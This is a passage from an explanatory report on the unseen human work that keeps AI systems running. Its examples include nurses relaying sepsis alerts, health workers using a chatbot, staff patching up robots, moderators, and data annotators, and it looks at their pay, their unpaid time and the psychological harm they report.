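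That omission makes it harder to say what the software achieved. According to Royer, hospital managers thought Sepsis Watch had dramatically improved the care of patients diagnosed with sepsis. Elish and Watkins wondered whether the alerts caused the improvement, or whether regular calls from nurses kept sepsis in the doctors' minds. Comparing wards before and after the launch can't separate the two explanations, because the alerts and calls began together. Doing so would require a comparison in which nurses also phoned about patients selected another way, such as by an older risk score.

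The answer matters to other hospitals because Duke licensed the model to a company in July 2019, and a hospital that buys the software doesn't get Duke's nurses. If the calls produced much of the benefit, a hospital that sends the same alerts straight to doctors' screens may get something closer to the pop-ups that staff used to cancel.

The evidence on Sepsis Watch is richer than the evidence on the drivers or the cashiers. An anthropologist with independent funding contributed to 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation, so the account doesn't rest only on what people said about themselves. However, Sendak and colleagues were writing about their own product, and Elish is an author of both studies, so the studies don't independently confirm each other.

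### When mediation becomes persuasion

In the cases so far, the other person's acceptance is easy to mistake for the mediator's success, as when the passenger stops complaining, the shopper pays, or the doctor looks at the patient. India's community health workers show why acceptance can be a poor measure of success.

More than a million women work as Accredited Social Health Activists, or ASHAs. They come from the villages they serve, have a few weeks of initial training, and advise families on vaccination, childbirth and contraception. Their advice comes from the public health system, but AI tools are beginning to supply some of it. In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024) gave 20 ASHAs in Rajasthan a WhatsApp chatbot that answers health questions from a library of material selected by doctors.

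One ASHA had been trying to reassure two women who feared that Antara, a contraceptive injection, would make them permanently infertile. She asked the chatbot, which replied that irregular periods were a temporary side effect and that the injection did not cause infertility. She explained this to the women and showed them the answer on her phone. Both came for the injection the next morning.

The chatbot had given her a clear answer to a factual worry, so the women could decide with better information. They also had reason to trust a neighbour who had taken the trouble to find out. A log of the exchange would contain one question and one answer, but not the conversation that evening.

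Many refusals have little to do with missing facts. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) had 20 ASHAs, also in Rajasthan, take a phone call from an actor playing a woman who wanted advice. The ASHAs learned only afterwards that the call was part of a study, and could then have the recording deleted. In one version, the caller had four daughters and a family that wanted her to keep trying for a son. She asked who would support her in old age, and who would cook and look after the children while she recovered from a sterilisation operation.

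The ASHAs often avoided such questions. They returned to the health risks of another pregnancy, denied that there was a problem, or promised help without saying what it would be. When one caller asked how to convince her husband and mother-in-law, the ASHA answered, "We will explain," and soon asked whether there was anything else. In 15 of the 20 calls, the ASHA left the caller to sort out the problem alone.

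One ASHA went further and offered to speak to the caller's mother-in-law, but only if the caller wanted her to. In her interview, the same ASHA recalled promising a woman that she would make her bread for her if the woman had the operation. This dealt with the woman's actual difficulty but gave the health worker more unpaid housework.

Sehgal and colleagues argue against judging ASHAs by how persuasive they are. India has a history of coercive population control, and ASHAs receive a payment for each sterilisation client they counsel, motivate and follow up. A woman who understands the options and declines has made a free choice, which may not be true of one who agrees because her husband and in-laws have agreed. In most of the calls, the ASHA never explicitly asked the caller what she herself wanted.

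When Sehgal and colleagues gave the ASHAs a chatbot for practising difficult conversations, two of them suggested playing its voice to reluctant relatives. An AI voice might be persuasive, but it would be repeating an explanation that didn't address the relatives' objection. The same concern applies to a driver who calms passengers with a confident but false explanation. Mediation can help people understand or contest a decision, or it can merely wear down their resistance, and counting accepted decisions doesn't distinguish between the two.

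These phone calls are a harsh test of the ASHAs' ability. ASHAs normally visit the same family many times, and the strategies described in the interviews take several visits, so they could not appear in a short call with a stranger. Some participants also seemed to think the government was assessing them.

The chatbot also relied on people. In the trial by Ramjee and colleagues, it forwarded questions it couldn't answer to the ASHAs' supervisors and waited for at least three of them to agree. Over 107 days it forwarded 264 clinical questions, and the supervisors reached agreement on only 19, about 7 per cent. An agreed answer took more than two days on average, by which time the ASHA had usually found out elsewhere. Most supervisors saw no incentive to take part, and some worried about being held responsible for a wrong answer. The designers had recognised that the software would need human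 help, but the supervisors had to fit that help into working days that were already full.

The ASHAs were also short of time. Of the 20 in the later study, 19 had heard of this chatbot, but none had used it in the previous month. When Sehgal and colleagues asked one of them about it, she talked about her workload and the digital forms she had to fill in.

### How much mediation there is

These studies show that mediation happens and what it consists of, but not how many hours it takes. Hours may also be the wrong unit for some of it. A nurse's chart reading has a beginning and an end, so a hospital could time it. Watching the mirror while driving may make a driver's shift more exhausting without making it longer, so an employer that paid only for extra minutes would record none of this work.

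The studies also lack the views of the people affected by the decisions. Sohn and colleagues interviewed drivers but not their passengers, and Moradi and colleagues interviewed cashiers but not shoppers. The interviews at Duke covered clinicians, technologists and administrators, and the woman on the phone to the ASHAs was an actor. Workers can say what they were trying to do, but they may be wrong about whether it helped. Some passengers might find the apologies irritating, and some shoppers surely notice when a cashier is being excessively helpful out of suspicion.

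None of this research has compared similar encounters with and without a mediator. Sohn and colleagues point out that driverless taxis and delivery robots remove the person who used to absorb the customer's annoyance, but not the decisions that cause it. A service that ran the same pooled routes with and without drivers could compare complaints, cancellations and repeat bookings. Fewer complaints on the driverless routes wouldn't necessarily mean less annoyance, because passengers may expect less sympathy without a driver and not bother to complain.

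## Maintenance, repair and moderation after launch

A driver or a nurse can make up for a single poor decision by an AI system, but someone also has to keep the system working from month to month. A trained model usually doesn't adapt as the world around it changes unless somebody updates it.

Suppose a camera system at a recycling plant recognises 95 per cent of bottles in familiar designs but only 60 per cent of those in a new design. It recognises about 93 per cent of all bottles when the new design makes up 5 per cent of them, but only 81 per cent when the new design's share reaches 40 per cent. Engineers call this drift, because the inputs have moved away from the data the system learned from. The software gives no error message, so the plant finds out only if someone inspects a sample of bottles. The correct answer to the same question can also change, as when the bank in the earlier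 example raised its overdraft fee.

Riek and Irani (2025) point out in *The Future Is Rosie?* that robots also have unreliable sensors and hardware that breaks down all the time. Even with experts in the room, repairs in the robotics laboratory described in the Social Science Research Council's *Behind the Curtain* often took several days to two weeks and needed several people. The engineers there thought constant failure was too ordinary to mention to outsiders.

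### Robots at an airport and a recycling plant

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Sarah Fox and colleagues observed and interviewed workers at an airport and a recycling plant in the United States that were introducing robots. Their paper *Patchwork* (2023) describes frontline workers continually calibrating, troubleshooting and repairing the machines.

*Stories from the Frontline* (Kang and Fox, 2022) describes the airport in more detail, drawing on the team's 20 months there and workshops with 16 cleaners. A manufacturer had supplied four floor-cleaning robots with disinfecting ultraviolet light for free, in exchange for being able to test early software and new parts at the airport. The robots stopped, spilled water or jerked back and forth when passengers came too close or a new sign blocked their mapped route. Two years into the trial, cleaners were still seeing these faults every day.

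Fox and colleagues distinguish three forms of patchwork, which Moradi and colleagues summarise:

- Compensating patchwork means doing the machine's job when it fails. At the recycling plant, a sorter stood beside the robots nearly all the time to collect the valuable plastics they dropped or missed, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Inside Recycling Facilities and the Robots that "Run" Them*.
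- Observation patchwork means watching for trouble, or "babysitting the robots". The sorters had worked out a routine of checking the plant's two robots every ten minutes.
- Collaborative patchwork means fitting the machine and its surroundings to each other. Spektor, Rodriguez and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Essential Labor*, report that workers cleaned up the stream of waste by hand before it reached the robots.

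This work takes skill. The sorters, almost all of them Latina women, built their own tools to clear trash that jammed the machinery. The airport's cleaners found that a robot that often broke down would keep running if they emptied its water tank and removed its scrubbers. It could then disinfect the floor with its light but no longer wash it, although judging it by operating hours would make this look like a success.

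The airport had not prepared its staff for the job. Antoni, the shift manager with the most training on the robots, had a maintenance checklist of 14 tasks and circled five that nobody had taught him. He often didn't know when the manufacturer had updated the software remotely, or whether it had dealt with a fault his team had reported. One employee followed the robots around to restart them and mop up, according to Spektor and colleagues, but other cleaners still got calls to stop their work and attend to a robot. One complained that this added ten minutes to the usual round. Some suggested hiring someone to look after the fleet full time.

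The recycling plant ran an extra day each month, on average, to make up for time spent on problems with the machines. In a month of 21 working days, that would add about 5 per cent. The figure doesn't separate the AI robots from the conveyor belts and other equipment, so it doesn't show how much upkeep the AI required.

### Why good repairs hide faults

Suppose 100 detergent bottles pass a sorting robot. The robot picks out 80 and the woman beside it picks out another 17. A manager who counts the bottles in the right pile gets 97 and may conclude that the robot hardly needs her. The more bottles she catches, the more accurate the robot appears. The manager would have to count her bottles separately to see that the robot had missed them.

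A repair can also leave the cause untouched. A facilities supervisor at the airport had worked out that the robots left trails of water because the software sent them through many unnecessary turns, which loosened the squeegee. Mopping protected passengers from falls, and anyone who inspected the floor afterwards would have found it dry, but the robots kept making the same turns.

Workers at the recycling plant recalled that executives came each month to admire the robots but showed less interest in the sorters. The sorters' pay hadn't changed, although their jobs had. Samantha Shorey, who studied the plant, and Estefania Rodriguez had earlier reviewed 50 news articles about automation in recycling. The articles quoted chief executives, designers and facility managers, but no workers.

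### Delivery robots in Seoul

Some of the people who worked with delivery robots in Seoul were supposed to stay out of sight, whereas the work at the airport and the recycling plant was visible but overlooked. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours over two weeks following the robots in two districts of the city. Operators in casual clothes and face masks walked behind the robots, carrying phones and controllers so they could change a route or fix a fault. When a robot reached a customer, the operator hid in a nearby building and came out only if the customer had trouble collecting the order. In the mornings, operators drove the robots by hand to their waiting positions. Cheon and Shin call this "staged autonomy".

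Shop staff did more of the upkeep. Someone from the shop had to carry the food outside and load it into the robot, whereas a human courier would have come in to pick it up. If an order was too big for one robot, staff split it between robots and called another with an "SOS" button. A courier with a full box might have hung the drinks from the handlebars. Staff did all this using an app separate from the shop's till, and the app kept beeping if they were slow to open the robot's lid.

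Passers-by also helped the robots get around. The robots honked or asked people to let them pass, but went quietly around dogs, signs and boxes. Couriers and cleaners who saw the robots every day learned when they would come and moved carts out of the way. The service therefore took some tasks from couriers but gave others to pedestrians, who were unpaid, and to workers whom somebody else was already paying, such as the person alone at a café counter.

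The study doesn't establish how often deliveries needed help. One building manager who saw a "young guy following along" assumed it was a test day, which suggests that some trips had no visible escort. Both districts were official test sites, and several shops had joined mainly for the publicity. Shops could refuse robot orders when they were busy, and some did.

### Getting a chatbot to work in an office

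*Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effort at a university, from the point of view of the employee who made it. He wanted colleagues without technical training to be able to ask Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, about spending from a staff development fund. The records for a single faculty would exceed 35,000 rows a year, too many for the model to process at once, so he wrote a program that combined and summarised them into short reports that Copilot could read.

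The program was easier for the employee than winning support for it. He had to reassure colleagues who feared for their jobs. A manager known for his IT expertise publicly questioned his job title, and a senior leader insisted that the project cost nothing and go through central approval. Progress once stopped for months until a senior academic stepped in. The employee eventually looked for partners in other faculties and a research centre.

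A user of the finished chatbot would see only a question and an answer, not the program or the negotiations. The arrangement also partly defeated its own purpose, because colleagues who were supposed to manage without technical help now depended on a program that one person had written outside the official systems. If the format of the records changes, somebody will have to find that program and understand it.

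This is one participant's account of the dispute, and his opponents might say they were exercising ordinary caution about data and budgets. Some of the delay may have been worthwhile. But whoever was right, the approvals and arguments were part of the work of making the chatbot usable.

### Checking the output

Many office workers do a smaller version of this upkeep whenever they read through an AI system's answer before using it. Law and Varanasi (2025), in *Generative AI & Changing Work*, reviewed 23 studies of 18 occupations, from software developers to social workers. People had handed routine tasks to AI and taken on what the review calls "AI managerial labor", which includes monitoring and refining the results. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, argues that checking AI output, rather than generating it, often limits how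 much people get done with AI.

Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand. With AI, drafting takes 5 minutes, and checking and correcting take 25, so the writer saves half an hour. A faster model that produces the draft in one minute saves only four more minutes. To save much more, the writer has to spend less time checking, and needs some reason to believe this is safe.

In a survey of 1,503 people in the United States, many said they checked AI output, for example against other sources online (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, 2026). People may overstate how careful they are. Software-engineering researchers surveyed for *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape* (2026) described their checks more specifically. One made sure that each citation pointed to a clear part of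 the cited paper, and another confirmed that a reworded passage still meant the same thing.

None of this research measured the hours involved. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) comes closer by asking workers how much time AI saved them and how much their output had changed. The correlation was 0.008, so people who saved more time did not tend to report larger gains in output. AI may still have raised output, since a correlation of zero is possible even if everyone produces more. Checking might explain some of the missing gains, but so might longer breaks or a fixed amount of work, and the survey can't distinguish between them.

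### Moderation as upkeep

Some of what the public posts on a platform or types into a chatbot will be material the operator doesn't want. Content moderators review this material to keep the service usable, at some risk to their health.

On a hypothetical video platform, a moderator reviews a queue of clips that users have reported or software has flagged as suspicious. She sees the clip, its caption and perhaps the account's history. She decides whether to remove it, leave it up, restrict it to adults or pass it to a specialist, and then which rule, if any, it breaks. The same footage of a killing may be propaganda in one post and evidence of a war crime in another. Her employer measures how many clips she reviews and how often an auditor agrees with her, so accuracy for her, as for the annotators in Sofia, means agreement with whoever wrote the rules.

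Each decision also produces a labelled clip that a developer can use to train a classifier. Suppose the classifier scores every new clip from 0 to 1. The platform automatically removes anything above 0.95 and sends clips between 0.5 and 0.95 to moderators. The queue gets shorter, but the average clip in it is harder to judge because the obvious cases are gone. If the target for clips per hour stays the same, the moderators' job becomes more demanding.

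A person reviews clips that score below 0.5 only if somebody reports them. So when the classifier fails to recognise a new kind of abuse, it gets few verdicts to learn from. Someone has to look through a sample of low-scoring clips to find what it misses. When the platform changes a rule, someone also has to work out which old verdicts are now wrong, or the classifier will keep learning the old rule.

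Moderation now also happens before a model's launch. Roosevelt Forward's *Patchwork Nation* (2025) describes contractors in the Philippines who removed violent images from social media a decade earlier. It reports that contractors in Kenya now remove the same kind of material from generative AI training data.

Some moderators are volunteers, such as those who write and enforce the rules of individual forums on Reddit. Volunteers also maintain much of the free, open-source software that AI systems run on. They fix bugs, review other people's changes and release updates when someone discovers a security hole. A company can build a product on their code without employing any of them.

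### Will better models remove the work?

Technology designers describe patchwork as a passing stage, according to Roosevelt Forward. The essay, by one of the researchers behind the concept, argues that the problems persist, citing tests in which AI failed at 70 per cent of project-management and software tasks. Those results are now well out of date, so they are weak evidence against the designers' view.

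They are right about some tasks. Software now does some of the simple labelling that people once did on Mechanical Turk. An AI agent can write and run a program like the one that summarised the university's spending records, and a better vision system would miss fewer bottles. Faults may also last less time than the airport trial suggests. The manufacturer was testing unfinished software there, so new faults could have appeared as the old ones disappeared.

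A better model helps less when the problem lies outside the model. It can't make a senior leader approve a project or stop a squeegee from wearing out. It also won't help much if the designers have misunderstood the job, and it might carry out the wrong task more reliably. Kawakami (2026) argues in *AI Failure Loops in devalued work* that such misunderstandings often occur in teaching, social work and home health care, where developers start from an oversimplified idea of what the workers do.

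The work of checking doesn't fall in proportion to the number of errors. If one document in ten contains a serious mistake, a checker reads ten on average to find one, and if the rate falls to one in a hundred, she reads a hundred. She could reasonably read only a sample, but then someone has to decide which mistakes the organisation can accept missing. It may stop checking lunch menus, but it probably shouldn't stop checking benefits decisions.

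Total upkeep also depends on how widely a system is used. If delivery robots need help 90 per cent less often but make 20 times as many deliveries, the people who help them have twice as much work. The studies in Seoul and at the airport recorded what the helpers did, but didn't count their hours across successive versions of the software. An operator that logs every intervention could do so.

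## Numbers of workers, pay, unpaid time and harm

Nobody has reliably counted the people who do data work. Writers often quote a World Bank range of roughly 150 to 430 million, but that range covers a much broader group.

### How many people do data work

The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (2023) estimated how many people do online gig work, meaning short jobs found through a website or app and done entirely online. This includes freelance translators and web designers as well as annotators on task platforms.

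The lower end of the range, 154 million, comes from platforms' user numbers, which the researchers had for about 60 per cent of the platforms and predicted from web traffic for the rest. Gig workers in the Bank's surveys used an average of 1.83 platforms, so the researchers divided the total by 1.83 to avoid counting people twice. The result is the number of people with an account, some of whom may never have done a task. The Bank's estimate of active workers is 52 million in one part of the chapter and 60 million in another.

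The upper end, 435 million, comes from a survey in 17 low- and middle-income countries in the summer of 2022. The questionnaire popped up when people mistyped a web address or followed a dead link. Of the 7,015 people who completed it, 956 had done online gig work in the past year. The researchers scaled this up to each country's internet users, used web traffic to extrapolate to the rest of each region, and added about 22 million for North America from older research.

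They also compared their results for Vietnam and the Philippines with estimates based on official labour-force data. For people whose main job was gig work, the two sets of figures were within about 20 per cent of each other. When the researchers included people who did gig work on the side, their figures were more than four times as high as the estimates from official data. The 435 million includes these occasional workers, so it is the least reliable number in the chapter.

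Neither figure measures how many people do data work. Casilli (2023) notes in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* that the estimate covers freelancing as well as small tasks, and the Bank doesn't separate them. The count also leaves out employees of outsourcing firms such as Sama, who don't have platform accounts. The survey took place a few months before ChatGPT came out and demand for human feedback grew.

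Estimates for the United States vary less but still differ widely. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), a study for Scale AI, estimates that about 200,000 people earned something from data annotation in 2024, plus 9,000 in full-time jobs. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA, a union at Google's parent company, and the campaign group TechEquity, estimates that the companies behind the largest models rely on "likely tens of thousands" of data workers.

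The gap may partly come from different definitions, because the larger figure includes anyone who did even one afternoon's work. Oxford Economics based its modelling on US industry revenue of about $3.8 billion. Divided among 200,000 people, that would be $19,000 each if the companies had kept nothing. Full-time work at $15 an hour pays about $31,000 a year, so most of the 200,000 probably worked part-time or for part of the year.

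### Pay for all the hours worked

Platforms usually advertise a rate for time spent on paid tasks. To find out what people earn for all their working time, one has to include the unpaid hours:

effective hourly pay = money received / (paid hours + unpaid hours)

A worker paid $15 an hour for 30 hours receives $450. If the job also takes 10 unpaid hours of looking for tasks, taking tests and waiting, the effective pay is $450 / 40, or $11.25 an hour.

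It isn't always obvious what to count as unpaid time. A worker who leaves the task page open while cooking gives up less than one who has to watch it because good tasks are taken quickly. Krista Pawloski, who worked on Mechanical Turk, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that people left their computers on all night and started work at 3 a.m. if a well-paid job came up.

Researchers measured effective pay most closely on Mechanical Turk, before it closed. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) used records from a browser add-on that 2,676 workers had installed to check tasks' hourly pay. From September 2014 to January 2017, the add-on logged when these workers accepted and submitted 3.8 million tasks. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4 per cent averaged more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The average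 client paid more than $11 an hour, but the lowest-paying clients posted much more of the work.

The add-on could record when a task began and ended but not what the worker did between tasks. When Hara and colleagues counted gaps of up to a minute as working time, the median worker's pay fell from $2.11 to $1.99 an hour. This still left out longer searches for work, so unpaid time probably lowered hourly pay by more than that.

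Toxtli, Suri and Savage (2021), in *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work*, built an add-on to time unpaid work such as finding good tasks, messaging clients and managing payments. They followed 100 workers through 40,903 tasks. The median wage was $3.76 an hour when only paid time was counted and $2.83 when unpaid time was included, a drop of a quarter. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a paper on documenting how crowd workers label datasets, cites another report that found 18 minutes of unpaid work for every paid hour, which would lower effective pay by 23 per cent. The dollar amounts are out of date, and the people in both add-on studies had chosen to take part. But two separate estimates put the loss close to a quarter, which makes that a reasonable first guess for similar platforms.

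### Recent evidence from four countries

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Median pay was $15 an hour, far below the rates that platforms advertise to doctors and lawyers. At 29 paid hours a week, that comes to $22,620 a year. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent said they were paid when there were no tasks.

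For someone with the median pay and hours, three unpaid hours of waiting a week would lower effective pay to $13.59, and eight would lower it to $11.76. These figures leave out qualification tests, which 53 per cent of respondents took without pay. Only 22 respondents had ever worked out their own effective pay, and 73 per cent of them believed they had earned less than the minimum wage for some period.

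Time limits create more unpaid work. One worker who checked videos for the contractor Telus described being paid for five minutes even if a video took ten. A former worker on Scale AI's platform Outlier had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if the attempt failed. Under that rule, the same effort earns less as the model gets safer.

Independent contractors in the survey reported a higher median rate ($20.50) than part-time employees ($14.60). However, 56 per cent of contractors said their training was unpaid, compared with 10 per cent of full-time employees, and US law doesn't guarantee contractors a minimum wage.

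The *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* recruited respondents through social media and worker networks. It stated at the start that one aim was to support organisations "working to build worker power," which may well have discouraged contented workers from taking part. The survey is therefore weaker evidence of how common these conditions are, but it is good evidence that they exist at many companies, since respondents named 28 employers.

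*Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) collected 639 complete questionnaires from workers in Egypt in 2024 by posting its survey as a task on two platforms, Microworkers and Clickworker. Respondents earned an average of $1.22 an hour, more than the Egyptian average of $1.01. But their income from platforms averaged about $59 a month, while the monthly minimum wage was about $147.

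The respondents spent about 12 hours a week on the platforms. At $1.22 an hour, a 40-hour week would bring in about $211 a month, well above the minimum wage. Short hours therefore explain more of their low monthly income than the hourly rate does, although nearly half had another job and may not have wanted full-time platform work. Earnings also varied widely. Nearly half of those who reported their earnings had made less than $30 in the previous month, and about 4 per cent had made more than $300. Raymond and colleagues don't make clear whether the hourly figure includes time spent looking for tasks.

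Getting paid can itself take work. One Egyptian worker said that Clickworker held his earnings for 39 days before sending them to PayPal, and that he then had to wait until the start of the next month to move them to his card. In the survey, 120 people said they used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to get paid. A survey that measures only time on the platform would leave out this work.

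For *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) spent eight months over more than a year in Bangladesh interviewing 34 people and observing about 60 hours of training classes. They describe the unpaid effort of becoming employable online. People rented computers in cyber-cafés, followed video tutorials in languages they barely knew, and copied the job descriptions of successful freelancers. Some took dozens of badly paid tasks to become more visible in the platform's search results. Others used borrowed identity documents to pose as Americans, because clients seemed to prefer Americans.

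Only 15 of the 34 did data annotation. The others included designers, writers and trainers, so the study is more informative about online freelancing in general than about annotation. It gives no wage distribution, but it shows costs that an hourly rate leaves out, such as renting a computer.

Workers with a regular employer can lose work for longer stretches. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026) describes how Lilian, a former moderator in Nairobi, was repeatedly put "on the bench" by her employer for months, without a stable income or any idea of when work would resume. Annual income is a better measure of her loss than the effective-pay formula, because counting those months as unpaid hours would wrongly treat them as time worked.

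### Why people take the work

Many people have good reasons to choose data work even when it pays badly. In the union's survey, 34 per cent of respondents had a disability. One worker had left an on-campus job after catching Covid three times, with worse lasting symptoms each time. A mother in Pennsylvania worked at home while her daughter played and napped, because the family couldn't afford childcare. Workers often said they wanted to stay in the job if the pay and conditions improved.

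The Scale AI study's findings are similar but more positive. Oxford Economics emailed randomly selected US annotators on Outlier in October 2025 and analysed 914 responses. Of the respondents, 94 per cent said income had attracted them to the work and 91 per cent said flexibility had. Half hoped to work in AI or a related field within five to ten years. Such moves were rare among the Indian annotators whom Wang and colleagues interviewed, so these hopes are weak evidence that annotation leads to a career in the field.

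The two American surveys don't necessarily contradict each other, because people can value choosing their hours and still resent waiting unpaid for a task. The flexibility also has limits, since 85 per cent of the union's respondents said their employer expected them to be on call when there were no tasks. A parent who stops work when a child wakes up may not be able to start again when the child goes back to sleep.

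In Egypt, 83 per cent gave financial need as their main motive. In Bangladesh, prestige mattered too, because platform work often counts as a technology job and gave people higher status in communities with little money or schooling. Rahman and Sultana found many of their participants through training centres, which probably attract people who believe in the work's prospects.

These reasons show that data work can be better than the alternatives, but the alternatives may be poor. A company can fairly say that it pays more than local employers if it uses the same measure of pay for both. In Egypt, the platforms pay more per hour but not per month. Workers also compare their pay with that of people elsewhere who do the same task. One Egyptian said that tasks paying $20 there paid $450 overseas. Nobody has verified that example, but it explains why a rate slightly above the local average may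 still feel unfair.

### What Sama's workers earned

The best-known dispute over pay concerns Sama's Kenyan operation. OpenAI hired it in 2021 to label harmful material, as Morgan Wilsmann recounts in an essay for SAIS Perspectives. The labels helped to train a filter that detects toxic text. In January 2023 TIME magazine reported that the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts with Sama specified $12.50 an hour. Sama replied that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 after tax, and that the $12.50 also had to cover buildings, benefits, supervisors and quality checks.

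Kenya has no single minimum wage, so whether Sama looks like a fairly good employer or a bad one depends on which minimum its pay is compared with. Wilsmann describes $1.32 an hour as more than double the minimum wage and argues that the real scandal is what the work does to people. TIME used the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi, $1.52 an hour, and by that standard the lowest-paid workers were earning too little.

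Sama and its workers also disagreed about the workload. Workers told TIME that Sama expected them to read between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, some of which described child sexual abuse, murder or torture. Sama put the number at 70. A worker would have about two minutes per passage at 250 passages a shift, and nearly eight minutes at 70. It should be possible to check these figures against Sama's task logs.

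### Psychological injury

Much of the evidence on harm to data workers consists of their own accounts. These can reliably show that people are suffering, but not how many have a particular illness. For example, nightmares can be a symptom of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which people relive a terrible experience, avoid reminders of it and stay constantly on edge. A moderator who reports nightmares may have PTSD, but only a clinician can diagnose it.

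The strongest clinical evidence comes from a Kenyan court case. More than 180 moderators who had reviewed Facebook content for Sama sued Meta, Facebook's owner, for $1.6 billion over conditions and pay, according to Coda Story. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that 144 of them had volunteered for assessment by Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi. He diagnosed PTSD, anxiety and depression. 81 per cent of the group had severe or extremely severe PTSD symptoms, mostly a year or more after leaving the job.

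Meta and Sama declined to discuss the claims because of the lawsuit. Meta said its contracts require counselling, training, round-the-clock on-site support and access to private healthcare. It also said reviewers can blur images, mute the sound or view material in black and white.

These are a doctor's diagnoses, so they are stronger evidence than questionnaire answers. But everyone he assessed was suing and had volunteered to be assessed, and there was no comparison group of similar people in Nairobi who had done other work. Even if none of the claimants he didn't assess had severe symptoms, about 117 of the 185, or 63 per cent, would have had them. That proportion is very high, but it can't be applied to moderators in general, because those who left the job unharmed had little reason to sue.

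The diagnoses don't show how much of the illness the job caused, either. Some people already have PTSD when they start. A Texas rater with complex PTSD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the content caused several problems for their well-being, and that the worst part was having to keep quiet about it for fear of losing the job. An employer could worsen an existing condition without causing it. To measure the job's effect, researchers would need to assess workers when they are hired and again later, and compare those who see violent material with those who don't.

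The evidence about the OpenAI project is weaker, because nobody has published an assessment of the whole team. TIME interviewed four Sama employees who had worked on it, and all four said the work had scarred them mentally. OpenAI told TIME that Sama was responsible for pay and mental-health support, and that it had understood workers could get counselling and refuse tasks without penalty. Sama said workers could have individual and group sessions with trained therapists, but the employees said the sessions were rare and unhelpful. OpenAI later told AFP that it takes appropriate action when contractors breach the conditions it sets. It can do so only if it finds out about a breach, which is harder when workers fear for their jobs.

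Labellers elsewhere describe similar distress. GIZ reports anxiety, depression, insomnia and symptoms consistent with PTSD among moderators and people who handle sensitive data in Africa and Asia. Its findings come from consultations and existing research, not medical examinations. A survey of 134 data workers in Kenya found a lack of extra pay for exposure to graphic content (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026, *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*). An American worker at Telus described seeing videos of people dying and cats being tortured, and feared that anyone who opted out might get no other tasks.

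The American survey has better figures on worker protections than on harm. Employers asked 70 per cent of respondents to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11 per cent said they would lose their jobs if they didn't sign. Sixty-two per cent said their employer offered no mental-health support, and only 1 per cent had a time limit on sensitive work.

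A study described in the Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *The Silent Toll of AI Safety* is using standardised questionnaires to measure PTSD, burnout and secondary trauma among moderators. Because everyone answers the same questions, researchers can compare groups more easily than they can with workers' stories, but a high score isn't a diagnosis. For example, if 100 out of 1,000 workers have PTSD, a questionnaire might correctly identify 80 of them but also flag 90 of the 900 who don't have it. Fewer than half of the 170 people flagged would have PTSD. Reporting that 17 per cent of the workers have it would overstate the true rate of 10 per cent, though the questionnaire would still be useful for deciding who should see a doctor.

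### Who the samples leave out

Researchers would need a random sample of data workers to estimate what share of them earn less than the minimum wage or have PTSD, but nobody has a register from which to draw one. Even a list of employers is hard to compile, as Pidoux and colleagues found in Africa.

Researchers therefore recruit workers wherever they can find them, which can greatly change the results. Suppose 20 per cent of workers are unhappy with their pay, and 40 per cent of them answer a union's survey, compared with 10 per cent of contented workers. Out of every 1,000 workers, 80 unhappy and 80 contented ones would respond, so the survey would find that half the workforce is unhappy. A larger sample recruited in the same way would have the same error, but the estimate would look more precise.

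Surveys that recruit through a platform can also miss people who no longer use it. Oxford Economics emailed randomly chosen annotators, which is better than an open invitation, but they all came from one platform. If the mailing list included only current users, the survey missed people who had quit in frustration or whose accounts the platform had closed. In the union's survey, 31 per cent had experienced a suspension. The Egyptian survey reached people who were looking for tasks on two platforms and were willing to do a half-hour questionnaire, so it would have missed those who had found better work elsewhere.

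Surveys of current moderators may underestimate injury, because people made ill by the work are more likely to have left. Court cases have the opposite bias, because people who were injured are more likely to sue. A company could help by giving independent researchers a list of everyone who worked on a project, including those who left, with their recorded hours and payments. The researchers could then survey people chosen at random from the list and report how many refused to take part.

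Raymond and colleagues want censuses and other official statistics to measure data work, ideally in the same way across countries. Such surveys would have to ask people what tasks they do, because moderators with customer-service job titles would otherwise be counted as call-centre workers.

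## Redesigning data work

A company that has no interest in its annotators' welfare may still want good data from them. How much it will pay to redesign their work depends partly on whether it can get good data without improving their welfare.

### Why a developer might care

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 people building AI for uses where mistakes are serious, such as cancer diagnosis, lending and wildlife protection. Twenty-three worked in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East or West Africa. Ninety-two per cent described at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with the data leads to a series of later ones, and 45 per cent described two or more in the same project.

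One team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike. After the launch, patrollers said the predicted places were wrong, and the team discovered that most past attacks were missing from the data. If patrollers had followed the model, they would have over-patrolled some areas while poachers moved to others. The patrollers might have noticed the gap much earlier, but developers mostly relied on people like them to collect data or fix problems, not to help decide what the data should contain.

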